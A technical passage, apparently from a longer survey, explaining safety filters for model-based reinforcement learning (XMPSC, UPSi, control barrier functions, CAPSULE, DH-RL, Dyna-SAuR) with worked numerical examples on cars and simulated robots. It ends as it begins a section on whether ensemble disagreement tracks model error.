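They also measured how the length of the plan affects exploration. An agent had to learn the dynamics of an upright pendulum, starting from 25 samples, with plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans it could go only one step outside the safe region, and it soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. With five, the ellipsoid at the end of the plan was often too large to fit into the safe region, so the agent became too cautious, at least until it had gathered more data. In these tests, Koller and colleagues set the width of the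 confidence intervals to a fixed value, because the width their theorem prescribes can be too conservative.

Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets, whereas Dyna-style methods already train an ensemble of neural networks on all their data. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds a predictive filter on an ensemble. The paper's algorithm, XMPSC, calculates a *tube* for each network. A tube is a chain of ellipsoids around the path that the network predicts. A plan passes only if every tube stays within the constraints and ends in the terminal set.

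XMPSC starts with data from a simple controller that performs the task poorly but keeps the machine safe. Gronauer and colleagues used 8,000 samples per task, less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples a second. They trained the policy with MBPO, so the filter's predictions and the imagined practice came from the same ensemble.

XMPSC generally broke the constraints far less often than five constrained reinforcement learning methods on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, although one of the five matched it on the drone. Its reward was somewhat lower than the best of theirs. Adding a physics model whose parameters were 20% off reduced violations by about another factor of ten. In further tests on the pendulum, larger ensembles reduced violations on average, while longer plans sped up learning but increased violations.

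The optimiser usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of time steps, but in the worst case on the arm it failed in about 39%. When it fails, XMPSC follows its previous plan. After $N$ failures in a row, XMPSC penalises constraint violations heavily instead of forbidding them.

XMPSC's proof of safety assumes an accurate ensemble, but the filter does not check whether the ensemble is accurate along the planned trajectory. Disagreement between the networks makes XMPSC more cautious, because tubes that point in different directions are harder to keep within the limits. But this helps only if the true outcome lies within the range of predictions. Suppose the car approaches an icy stretch in front of a wall at 5 m/s, and the five networks predict decelerations between 1 and 6 m/s². The lowest predicted deceleration gives a stopping distance of 12.5 m, so with 15 m of ice before the wall, XMPSC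 may approve the plan if the predicted noise is small. If the ice allows only 0.5 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop and hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

Gronauer and colleagues recognise that a model can be accurate only where it has data, so they rely on the terminal set to keep the agent near those regions, since every plan has to return to the set within $N$ steps. They also delay updates to the terminal set by several training rounds so that the agent cannot immediately exploit a mistaken prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider this insufficient and describe XMPSC's reachable sets as heuristic, because the method does not stop a plan from passing through states and actions where the model lacks data.

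### UPSi

UPSi, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, adds this missing check. On the icy road, it would reject any plan that crosses the ice until the ensemble has enough data about ice to predict reliably. Wabersich and Zeilinger had already restricted their plans to regions of confidence. UPSi contributes a way to do this with a probabilistic ensemble, together with a tube that provably contains every possible outcome if certain assumptions hold.

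UPSi combines the networks into a single prediction, with a mean $\bar f$ and a noise variance $\bar\Sigma$, and gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. It therefore needs only one tube. The planned path is $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_N$, and the tube around it consists of ellipsoids $\mathcal P_n$, each centred on $z_n$, with a size and shape given by a matrix $P_n$. The optimiser solves

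$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ &\lVert a-u_0\rVert^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & z_0=s,\quad P_0=0,\\ & z_{n+1}=\bar f(z_n,u_n),\quad P_{n+1}=\Phi(P_n,K_n,z_n,u_n),\\ & x\in\mathbb S,\quad v\in\mathbb A,\quad (x,v)\in\mathbb C\quad\text{for all } x\in\mathcal P_n,\ n<N,\\ & \mathcal P_N\subseteq\mathbb T\end{aligned}$$

where $v = u_n+K_n(x-z_n)$.

The tube starts as a single point because the agent knows its current state. After that, the mean prediction moves the centre, and the rule $\Phi$ updates the shape. The matrix $K_n$ represents feedback. If the car is faster than planned, it brakes harder than planned, which limits how far it can stray. The action $v$ is the planned action plus this correction. It depends on where in the tube the car ends up, so the constraints have to hold for every state in the tube. The certain set $\mathbb C$ contains the states and actions where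 the networks disagree little compared with the noise they predict. The final condition requires the whole last ellipsoid to fit inside the terminal set.

### How the tube grows

At each step, three things determine the tube's new width. First, a deviation that already exists carries over to the next step, and the dynamics and the feedback make it larger or smaller. Second, the environment adds fresh noise. Third, UPSi uses a linear approximation to calculate how deviations carry over, so it has to allow for the error in this approximation. The rule $\Phi$ combines them in two stages:

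$$Q_{n+1}=(1+\beta^{-1})\,F_nP_nF_n^\top+(1+\beta)\,\epsilon\,\bar\Sigma_n$$

$$P_{n+1}=(1+\tau^{-1})\,Q_{n+1}+(1+\tau)\,(e_n^{\max})^2 I$$

The matrix $F_n$ describes how a small deviation changes in one step, including the effect of feedback. The number $\epsilon$ now sets how many standard deviations of noise the tube has to cover ($\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in one dimension), and $e_n^{\max}$ is the largest possible linearisation error. The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so UPSi encloses it in a slightly larger one and chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\tau$ to keep that ellipsoid small.

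In one dimension the weights drop out and the half-widths simply add. If $w$ is the tube's current half-width and $w'$ the next one, then

$$w'=\lvert F\rvert\,w+\sqrt{\epsilon\,\bar\Sigma}+e^{\max}$$

Suppose the only state variable is the car's speed. Partway through the plan, the speed may be up to 0.2 m/s above or below the planned value, so $w = 0.2$. For every 1 m/s of excess speed, the feedback brakes 4 m/s² harder. Over 0.05 s this removes a fifth of the deviation, so $F = 0.8$ and 0.16 m/s remains. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, and with $\epsilon = 9$ the tube covers three standard deviations, which adds 0.06 m/s.

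If the noise is the same at every speed, the linearisation error is at most

$$e^{\max}=\tfrac12\,\ell\,\bigl(w+\lvert K\rvert\,w\bigr)^2$$

where $\ell$ limits how sharply the dynamics can curve. With $\ell = 0.01$ and $K = -4$, this is $\tfrac12\times0.01\times(0.2+0.8)^2 = 0.005$ m/s. The new half-width is therefore $0.16+0.06+0.005 = 0.225$ m/s.

If the same conditions hold at every step, the tube keeps widening until it levels off at 0.4 m/s, where the feedback removes as much width as the noise and the linearisation error add. Without feedback, noise alone would add 2.4 m/s over 40 steps. The linearisation error grows with the square of the width, so strongly curved dynamics can prevent the tube from levelling off, as would happen in this example if $\ell$ were twice as large.

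The width of the tube also limits what the agent may plan. With a half-width of 0.2 m/s and a speed limit of 10 m/s, the planned speed can be at most 9.8 m/s. The feedback may need up to 0.8 m/s² of extra braking, so a plan can use only 4.2 of the available 5 m/s².

The certain set needs a similar margin. UPSi gives each state-action pair a certainty score from 0 to 1. If speed and acceleration are treated as two axes of the same space, the actual pair in the example can be up to $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2}\approx0.82$ away from the planned one. If the score changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, it can be about 0.04 lower at the edge of the tube than on the planned path. With a threshold of 0.9, the planned path must score at least about 0.94.

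Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the plan. This holds inside the certain set if the noise is bounded, the dynamics are smooth, and the model has no bias and does not underestimate the noise. In the proof, the tube and the set of reachable states start as the same point. At each later step, the next state differs from the planned one by a carried-over deviation, a noise term and a linearisation error. The new ellipsoid is large enough for every combination of the three, so it contains every possible next state. Proving that UPSi always keeps the system safe also requires showing that the filter never runs out of plans, which takes further assumptions.

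They checked the tube on a simulated cart-pole by running the same plan 100,000 times with random noise, and the tube contained the simulated trajectories throughout. However, they had trained the ensemble on plenty of data and knew the noise bound and the smoothness constants. The check therefore confirms the tube's geometry but doesn't test how UPSi behaves near the edge of its data.

### Letting the terminal set grow

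At first, UPSi's terminal set covers only the region where the initial controller is known to keep the system safe. If the set stayed this small, the agent could never go further than $N$ steps from it. UPSi therefore enlarges it after each episode. Whenever the filter has found a valid plan, every state in that plan's tube has a verified route into the current terminal set, so UPSi can add the whole tube:

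$$\mathbb T^{\,j+1}=\mathbb T^{\,j}\cup\{\text{all tubes of valid plans found in episode } j\}$$

For example, the car with 10-step plans can at first drive at up to 2.5 m/s, because it must be able to stop within half a second. At the end of the episode, UPSi can add states with speeds up to 2.5 m/s and enough room to stop. In the next episode, a plan only has to slow the car to 2.5 m/s, so the car may drive at 5 m/s. In the fourth episode, it can reach 10 m/s with the same short plans. This assumes that the car drives close to its permitted speed in every episode, that the model's uncertainty is low at each new speed, and that more data never make the model worse. If more data did make it worse, a route valid in one episode might not be valid in the next.

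In practice, a union of thousands of ellipsoids is too complicated for an optimiser. Frauenknecht and colleagues remove outliers from the states where the filter found plans, then fit a simple convex shape around the rest. XMPSC similarly uses the smallest convex shape that contains all such states. A convex shape can include states that no plan has covered. For example, if a robot has found plans on both sides of a pillar, the shape includes the pillar. Frauenknecht and colleagues accept this loss of rigour because the simplification restricts exploration less.

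The tests also left out the feedback and the allowance for linearisation error. Even so, UPSi had fewer failures than XMPSC on three simulated tasks. Its optimiser took 10 seconds or more on average to approve a single action on a simulated drone, which is far too slow for a real one.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the check cheaper by looking only one step ahead. It assigns each state a number $h(s)$, which is positive or zero inside a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The filter then requires

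$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

An action may therefore use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining margin. If $h$ starts positive or zero, it can never become negative, so the system stays in the set. With a poorly chosen $h$, the system can reach states where no available action satisfies the condition, and a valid barrier function has to rule this out.

For the car, a suitable $h$ is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance, $v^2/10$. At 10.3 m from the wall and 10 m/s, $h$ is 0.3 m. With $\alpha = 1$, $h$ may fall to zero in the next step, so the car again has to brake at about 2 m/s². With $\alpha = 0.2$, $h$ has to stay above 0.24 m, so the car has to brake at about 4.4 m/s².

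A smaller $\alpha$ also makes the filter intervene earlier. A car coasting towards the wall at 10 m/s loses half a metre of margin per step, so the filter starts to brake 10.5 m from the wall with $\alpha = 1$ and 12.5 m from it with $\alpha = 0.2$.

The car's barrier function $h$ takes one line of school physics, but a valid one is often hard to find, according to *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025). *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns $h$ by training a neural network to give positive values to recorded safe states and negative values to recorded unsafe ones. An additional training term uses an ensemble of dynamics models to favour functions whose barrier condition can be met. This approach needs examples of unsafe states, so some violations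 have to be recorded before training.

In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead learn the dynamics and use them to construct the barrier constraint. They restrict the ensemble so that the predicted change in state varies linearly with the action, which lets them find the smallest correction to an action with quadratic programming, a fast standard method. They train the ensemble before the agent starts to act, because earlier work found that learning a model of this form during the agent's training can be unstable.

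To allow for errors in the model, CAPSULE applies the barrier function to a pessimistic prediction. The corrected action $a$ has to satisfy

$$h\bigl(s+\hat f_0(s)+\hat g(s)\,a-p\,\bar\sigma(s)\bigr)\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s)-\zeta$$

Here $\hat f_0$ is the predicted change in state if the action is zero, $\hat g$ is the effect of the action, $\bar\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation of the noise, and $p$ is the number of standard deviations to allow for. The slack $\zeta$ lets the agent violate the constraint, at a high penalty, when no action can satisfy it.

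If the car's distance after the next step is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and $p = 2$, the margin is 10 cm. At 10.3 m from the wall and 10 m/s, this margin raises the required braking from 2 to 3 m/s² if $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha = 0.2$, the car would have to brake at 5.4 m/s², but its brakes deliver only 5 m/s², so the filter has to use the slack.

This margin has two weaknesses. CAPSULE calculates $\bar\sigma$ by averaging the noise that the networks predict, and ignores how much their mean predictions differ. On ice, the five networks might each predict little noise but very different decelerations, and the margin would stay small where the model lacks data. The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state, which is cautious for the distance to a wall but not for speed, where higher values are worse and the margin would have to be added.

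CAPSULE also trains a second network, the compensator, to imitate past corrections. The agent adds the compensator's output to the policy's action before the barrier check, so over time the check should have less to correct. The policy learns from real steps with a model-free algorithm, so CAPSULE is not a Dyna-style method.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, which had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. They compared it with three constrained methods, two of which used Lagrange multipliers, and set the cost limit of all three to zero. After a million training steps, CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and far fewer than the others on Walker. One of the Lagrangian methods earned more reward on both robots by breaking the speed limit. On HalfCheetah, where an episode continues after a violation, all the methods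 had many more violations, though CAPSULE still had the fewest.

These counts come from evaluation episodes that Narava and colleagues ran after each policy update, so they do not directly measure how often the agent broke the limit while exploring. CAPSULE also needs a million recorded transitions in advance, compared with 8,000 for XMPSC. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would take almost 14 hours to collect the million transitions, and it would have no filter to protect it during that time.

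## Training a safety filter inside the learned model

A predictive filter has to search for a new plan at every time step, which can be too slow for a real machine. Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network in advance to output which actions are permissible in the current state. Running the trained network takes one quick calculation, even if the danger is a hundred steps ahead.

Such a network has to learn from failures. Learning how late a car can brake requires braking too late, usually many times. On a real car this would cause the crashes the filter is meant to prevent, but crashes in a learned model harm nobody. The model can also run many attempts at once. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, Dyna-SAuR runs 500 imagined rollouts in parallel. The engineer has to supply a definition of failure and some initial data, but not a terminal set, backup controller or barrier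 function.

Other researchers apply the same idea to robots that use cameras. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes filters trained in a world model, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers (544 in one experiment) and predicts how those numbers change. A second network learns to recognise failures from these numbers, which helps when nobody can write a formula for the failure.

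A filter trained this way inherits the model's errors, as Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie*. If the model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the filter will intervene too late. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two obstacles, one of which the car never entered in the training data. When the model predicted a drive into that obstacle, the imagined car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts would learn that the obstacle is harmless. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats every imagined transition with high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. Dyna-SAuR follows the same principle.

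### DH-RL

Dyna-SAuR extends DH-RL, an earlier method that learns a filter by trial and error in a simulator. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, observed that a system is ultimately kept safe by a restriction on the action in each state. Earlier methods derived this restriction from a learned barrier function or something similar, whereas DH-RL learns it directly.

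The restriction takes the form of a *discriminating hyperplane*, a boundary that divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. With two action variables the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a flat plane. For each state, the network outputs a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and the filter permits an action $a$ only if

$$w\cdot a\ge b$$

The actions that satisfy the constraint form a *half-space*, everything on one side of the boundary. Suppose the car's actions run from −1 (full braking, 5 m/s²) to 1 (full acceleration). With $w=-1$ and $b=0.4$, the constraint permits only actions from −1 to −0.4, so the car must brake at 2 m/s² or more. This is roughly the restriction it needed when it was 10.3 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s.

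When each action variable has a fixed range, finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) reports solving around 1,000 problems of this kind per second, which is fast enough for most robots.

Lavanakul and colleagues trained the network in two ways. If an engineer knows a set of states in which the system can remain forever, a program can try many actions from each state, label each action by whether it takes the system out of the set, and fit the boundary to the labels. Such a set is hard to construct for a robot whose feet strike the ground, so the second way, DH-RL, uses reinforcement learning. At each step the network draws $w$ and $b$ from two normal distributions. The program then tries a random permitted action or, occasionally, a random action from the full range. The reward is positive if the next state satisfies the constraints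 and zero or negative otherwise. An optional bonus helps when the network would otherwise place the boundary outside the range of available actions.

The resulting filter does not depend on the task. On a cart-pole, Lavanakul and colleagues used one filter for three tasks without retraining it: balancing the pole, holding the cart near the edge of its permitted track, and moving the cart as fast as possible. The filtered agents broke the limit far less often than PPO-Lagrangian, which had to learn safety again for each task. On HalfCheetah, which has 16 state variables and six motors, the filter did no better than PPO-Lagrangian on safety. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the task policy led the robot into different situations from those the filter was trained on.

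DH-RL does not make training itself safe. The filter took about 5 million steps to train on each of the two machines, and it learned by breaking the constraints, so DH-RL needs an accurate simulator. Dyna-SAuR trains its filter in the learned model instead.

### The training loop

As revised in November 2026, Dyna-SAuR repeats these steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all real transitions recorded so far.
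2. Train the filter policy $\mu$ from scratch, using only rollouts in the ensemble.
3. Measure how long the filter keeps new rollouts safe, and return to step 2 until the average length stops improving.
4. Train the control policy $\pi$ from scratch under the filter, partly in the model and partly on the real machine, for 40,000 real steps.
5. Add the real transitions to the data, which enlarges the certain set, and start again.

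The real machine runs only in step 4, where every action passes through the filter. Whenever the filter changes an action the control policy proposed, the policy loses some reward.

Dyna-SAuR decides whether an imagined transition belongs to the certain set by drawing one random outcome of the environment's noise and measuring how much uncertainty about that outcome remains. The set can therefore include familiar but unpredictable ground, such as loose gravel, and exclude unfamiliar ice.

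The set can grow because the networks' predictions often still agree slightly beyond the recorded data. If the car's records stop at 5 m/s, the first filter may allow 5.5 m/s. The control policy then has an incentive to drive at 5.5 m/s. The new data make the model reliable up to perhaps 6 m/s, which the next filter allows. UPSi's terminal set grows similarly, but it needs a verified initial set, whereas Dyna-SAuR starts from whatever region the initial data cover well enough.

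Most of the computation happens between these periods of real driving. Eisele and colleagues trained the filter on one H100 graphics processor, where a single run took about 40 minutes for a cart-pole and 7 hours for Walker. The filter that runs on the machine itself is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, followed by the quadratic program.

Dyna-SAuR's filter is faster than UPSi because it doesn't query the ensemble before every action, but it contains only what it learned from the ensemble during training. If a gust of wind pushes a drone out of the certain set, the network still outputs a half-space, but it has had little training in such states, and the filter gives no warning that the output is unreliable.

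### From a vector to a half-space

DH-RL's network outputs $w$ and $b$ separately. In Dyna-SAuR, the filter policy outputs a single vector $u$ with as many components as the action has and a length between 0 and 1. A fixed formula turns it into a half-space:

$$w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2},\qquad b=\bigl(2\lVert u\rVert_2-1\bigr)\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert u\rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of $u$, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s components. The direction of $u$ determines which actions the filter favours, and its length determines how many it forbids.

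For example, take a robot with two motors and let $u=(0.3, 0.4)$. The length of $u$ is 0.5, so $w=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b=(2\times0.5-1)\times1.4=0$. Now the control policy proposes the action $(-0.5, 0.2)$. Since $w\cdot a=-0.3+0.16=-0.14$ is less than 0, the filter forbids it. The nearest permitted action lies 0.14 further along $w$:

$$(-0.5,\ 0.2)+0.14\times(0.6,\ 0.8)=(-0.416,\ 0.312)$$

If $u$ keeps its direction but changes its length, the same proposal fares differently:

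| $u$ | Length | $b$ | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.2) | 0.25 | −0.7 | (−0.5, 0.2), unchanged |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | (−0.416, 0.312) |
| (0.45, 0.6) | 0.75 | 0.7 | (0.004, 0.872) |

The formula follows from the shape of the action range. Each action variable runs from −1 to 1, so $w\cdot a$ reaches its maximum, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, in the corner where each component of $a$ has the same sign as the matching component of $w$. It reaches its minimum, $-\lVert w\rVert_1$, in the opposite corner. A boundary therefore cuts through the range only if $b$ lies between these two values. As the length of $u$ increases from 0 to 1, the factor $2\lVert u\rVert_2-1$ increases from −1 to 1, so $b$ covers exactly this interval. Eisele and colleagues prove that every boundary that cuts through the range corresponds to exactly one $u$.

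The search is harder if the network outputs $w$ and $b$ directly. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ leaves the half-space unchanged, so infinitely many outputs have the same effect. Other outputs are useless because they put the boundary outside the action range, so the filter permits either every action or none. With a single action variable, and with $w$ and $b$ drawn at random between −1 and 1, a quarter of all pairs would permit every action and another quarter would permit none. The algorithm learns little from such pairs about where the boundary should be. When Eisele and colleagues removed the mapping and learned $w$ and $b$ directly, they did not obtain a reliable filter on either of their two test machines.

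Under this mapping, the length of $u$ also determines how much the filter restricts the agent. The filter permits almost every action when the length is close to 0, and only actions near one corner when it is close to 1. Training can therefore discourage unnecessary restrictions by penalising long vectors.

### The reward for the filter

The filter policy has its own reward, which ignores the task. In each imagined step it receives

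$$r^{\mathrm{SF}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the state is safe and the transition is in the certain set}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the rollout stops after the penalty. At the discount factor that Eisele and colleagues use, $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 100, which is worth as much as losing 1 at every step forever. A rollout that fails after $T$ steps has the return

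$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

The longer the filter prevents failure, the higher its return. The return is −100 for an immediate failure, about −60 for a failure after 22 steps, 0 after 69 steps and almost 100 if the failure is very far off. Eisele and colleagues use this relationship to turn the predicted return into a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

Unlike SMBPO, Dyna-SAuR does not need a carefully calculated penalty. The filter's reward contains nothing that competes with safety, so later failures would still score higher than earlier ones if the penalty were larger or smaller.

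In the model, leaving the certain set carries the same penalty as hitting the wall, so the filter learns to steer the car away from unfamiliar ice well before reaching it. A second threshold limits the uncertainty that accumulates over a rollout. A rollout that exceeds this limit ends without a penalty, because long predictions become unreliable even when the uncertainty at each step is acceptable.

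Safety alone does not determine a useful filter. A filter that makes the car brake all the time would earn the full reward, but the car would never get anywhere. Dyna-SAuR therefore adjusts the filter policy to maximise

$$Q^{\mathrm{SF}}\bigl(s,\mu(s)\bigr)-c\,\lVert\mu(s)\rVert_2$$

where $Q^{\mathrm{SF}}$ is the predicted return of the filter and $c$ sets the price of restrictions. If two filters are equally safe, the one that forbids less wins.

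Eisele and colleagues set $c$ to 0.1 for the cart-pole and 1 for Walker. These values are small compared with the returns, which range from −100 to 100, but they can matter when the risk of failure is small or distant. Suppose that $c=1$ and that the filter could shorten its vector in some state from 0.75 to 0.25, which reduces the penalty by 0.5. A failure 200 steps later would lower the return by about 27 compared with no failure, so the smaller penalty would justify an additional failure risk of almost 2%. A failure 22 steps away would lower the return by 160, so the same reduction would justify only about 0.3%. The filter therefore accepts a little risk in return for more freedom, which makes it slightly more permissive than safety alone would allow.

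The reward also determines what the filter does when failure is unavoidable. The mapping always permits some action, and the filter favours the one that postpones failure longest, which may not be the least harmful. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead scores actions by the worst harm they are predicted to cause. In tests, a humanoid robot that was pushed hard while standing near a protected region gave up its balance and fell away from that region. A filter that only counted the steps until the robot hit the ground would not account for the direction of the fall.

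### What the filter practises on

The filter should work in every state the machine may reach and for every action a control policy may propose, but no training run can cover all of these. A neural network also predicts returns more accurately where it has more examples, so Eisele and colleagues concentrate the training where mistakes would matter most.

The rollouts start from a mixture of states. For Walker, 10% are normal starting positions, 45% come from earlier rollouts that ended in failure and 45% from rollouts that earned a high task reward. For the cart-pole, the shares are 5%, 30% and 65%.

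Training rollouts start from the machine's normal starting positions, because the real machine will begin there, and from states in failed rollouts, where the filter does not yet work. The states from failed rollouts should come from early enough before the crash that the filter can still prevent it. A car with a top speed of 10 m/s may be unable to stop in time 20 steps before it hits a wall, but could still have stopped 60 steps before. Starting from the earlier state teaches the filter when to intervene.

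The ideal starting point lies just before failure becomes unavoidable. Finding it requires knowing how long a machine can delay failure once it is unavoidable, which SMBPO calls $H^*$. Nobody can calculate this exactly for most machines, so Eisele and colleagues guess a range, taking states from 10 to 50 steps before failure for the cart-pole and 20 to 100 steps for Walker.

Training also starts from states with high task reward, because an overly strict filter does the most damage where the control policy performs well, for example in the middle of a fast stride. With more practice in these states, the penalty on long vectors can remove more of the unnecessary restrictions there. To avoid starting from hopeless states, Dyna-SAuR uses only rollouts that did not fail and whose predicted filter return exceeds a threshold.

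Training the filter also requires a source of unsafe actions. Drawing control policies at random would be inefficient, because the space of possible policies is unlimited and a finite sample would cover little of it. Eisele and colleagues argue that training only has to cover the combinations of states and actions that policies could produce, regardless of which policy each action came from.

In half of the rollouts, the proposals come from the latest control policy with some noise added, which prepares the filter for behaviour it will probably have to correct. In the other half, the proposals are pure noise, which covers behaviour that the current policy would not show. Both halves use *pink noise*, in which successive values resemble one another. Pink noise can push a cart in the same direction for many steps, while independent random pushes would largely cancel out and leave the cart near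 its starting point.

### When one half-space is not enough

The theory behind DH-RL and Dyna-SAuR assumes *control-affine* dynamics, in which the state changes at a rate that consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the action:

$$\dot s=f_0(s)+g(s)\,a$$

For instance, if the car brakes twice as hard, its speed falls twice as fast. Lavanakul and colleagues note that many mechanical systems have this form or can be rewritten in it.

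Suppose that $h(s)$ measures the remaining margin, as a barrier function does, and is zero at the boundary of the viable states. To keep the system from crossing the boundary, the action must not let the margin shrink any further:

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\bigl(f_0(s)+g(s)\,a\bigr)\ge0$$

Only the second term contains the action, and it is linear in the action. The condition therefore has the form $w\cdot a\ge b$, so at a smooth boundary the permitted actions form a half-space. Away from the boundary, every action is acceptable for a moment, so the filter does not have to restrict the choice.

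The argument fails if the response to an action is not proportional. On some roads, firm braking stops a car fastest, while full braking locks its wheels and makes it slide, so near a wall only the middle of the braking range might be safe. A half-space can set a minimum or a maximum amount of braking, but not both. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) reports a similar restriction for another family of fast filters. A simple quadratic form always exists for control-affine systems that meet a stability condition, but not necessarily for others.

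Even control-affine systems can have boundaries with corners, where two limits apply at once. Suppose a robot with two motors may use only actions with both components positive, which is a quarter of its range. The largest half-space that contains no forbidden action is $a_1+a_2\ge1$, and it includes only half of the permitted actions. With six motors and a similar limit on each, it would include 1 in 720. If the permitted actions form two separate groups, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle, the filter must exclude one of them. A half-space can still be safe here, but it may restrict the control policy much more than necessary. Lavanakul and colleagues list multiple constraints as future work.

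Walker does not satisfy the assumptions either. The theory requires dynamics that vary smoothly with the state, but the robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground. Only experiments therefore support using a half-space on Walker. Eisele and colleagues leave extending the theory beyond control-affine systems to future work.

Model uncertainty creates a further difficulty for any machine. The derivation above concerns the boundary of viability, but Dyna-SAuR's filter also has to keep the machine inside the certain set, and the physics gives no reason for that set to be a half-space. Every half-space that cuts through the action range contains at least one corner, where every motor works at full force in one direction or the other. If the car's records contain only gentle braking and gentle acceleration, the certain set covers the middle of the range. Any half-space the filter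 chooses will then also permit full braking or full acceleration, and the records contain no examples of either.

The initial data must therefore include strong actions as well as gentle ones. Eisele and colleagues recorded their data with a controller that kept the machine upright, but they added noise to its actions and replaced every second one with an action drawn at random from the whole range. A cart-pole has one action variable, and 30,000 steps were enough. Walker has six and needed 4 million, because the model has to be accurate across half-spaces of a six-dimensional range in every state the filter is meant to cover. At 20 decisions a second, a real robot would take about 56 hours to record that many steps, without any filter to protect it. The method requires only a failure set and initial data, but collecting that data can be difficult for a machine with many motors.

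Other filters do not use a half-space. UNISafe compares the predicted next state with a safety threshold and switches to a fallback policy if the proposed action fails the test. This works for any shape of permitted set, but the switch can be abrupt. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid abrupt changes of control for human drivers. Its filter uses a network trained to score combinations of states and actions, and looks for the action closest to the driver's that still has an acceptable score. It does not need a control-affine model. In a racing simulator study with 83 people, this filter gave drivers a stronger sense of control than one that switched to a fallback, and was at least as robust.

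A learned score can have any shape, so finding the nearest acceptable action may take a long search when there are many motors. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the correction directly, and used it on a humanoid with 29 joints. This is fast but approximate, since the network may output an action that the learned score rates as unacceptable. With a half-space, the filter can satisfy the constraint $w\cdot a\ge b$ exactly, but the constraint may describe the safe actions poorly. FAITH also learns without a model, so it needs a simulator in which the robot can fail, as DH-RL does.

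### Policies the filter has not met

A filter policy chooses its half-space from the state alone. If every action in that half-space were safe in every state, the filter would protect any control policy. Dyna-SAuR's training does not establish this, because it tests only actions sampled from the noisy control policy or from pure noise. The filter receives no penalty for allowing an unsafe action that neither source produces.

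The gap is largest for extreme actions. The pure noise has a scale of 0.33 on a range from −1 to 1, so it seldom produces full force on one motor and almost never on all six of Walker's motors at once. Yet every half-space includes at least one such action. If the previous control policy did not use it either, the filter may permit it without having been trained on its consequences.

Dyna-SAuR trains a new control policy from scratch in each round, under a safety filter that has already been trained. The filter's training used pure noise and a noisy version of the previous control policy as sources of actions. Pure noise resembles the new policy early in the round, when it acts almost at random, and the noisy version may resemble it late in the round. Between these stages, the new policy can behave in ways that neither source covers, and it might propose an action that the filter wrongly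 permits. If that action appears to earn more reward, training will tend to make it more common.

Such a mismatch occurred with DH-RL on HalfCheetah. DH-RL trained its filter on random actions and then left it unchanged while a task policy learned. Dyna-SAuR reduces the problem by including the latest control policy in the filter's training and by retraining the filter after every 40,000 real steps. If a policy's actions expose a gap in the filter, retraining can close it, but the real machine may have failed by then.

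The check in step 3 might not reveal the gap beforehand. It uses 2,000 rollouts for the cart-pole and 1,000 for Walker, with proposals from the same two sources as in training. It also compares the average rollout length with earlier results instead of requiring a particular failure rate. Eisele and colleagues chose this rule to keep the training time reasonable. A stricter test would search for the permitted action that does the most damage in each state, but it would need more computation.

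UNISafe depends less on the choice of practice policies because it estimates how safe each state is under the best available action, whatever a control policy would do there. The filter then allows a proposed action only if it leads to a state from which the fallback policy can still avoid failure. In principle this works for every control policy, but only if the estimate is accurate in all the states those policies can reach. The estimate still comes from the same kind of learned model.

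## Whether the model's uncertainty shows where it is wrong

Dyna-SAuR, UPSi and UNISafe all keep a machine away from states and actions where the predictions of an ensemble's networks differ. This protects the machine only if the networks' errors are small wherever their predictions are similar, and whether the errors are small there depends on why the predictions are similar.

### Why networks agree

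Training corrects any network that predicts wrongly where data is plentiful, but where there is none, each network extends the patterns it has fitted in its own way. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with two maps of one trained model, one showing its true error and the other the disagreement among its networks. Error and disagreement are both low near the training data and rise farther from it.

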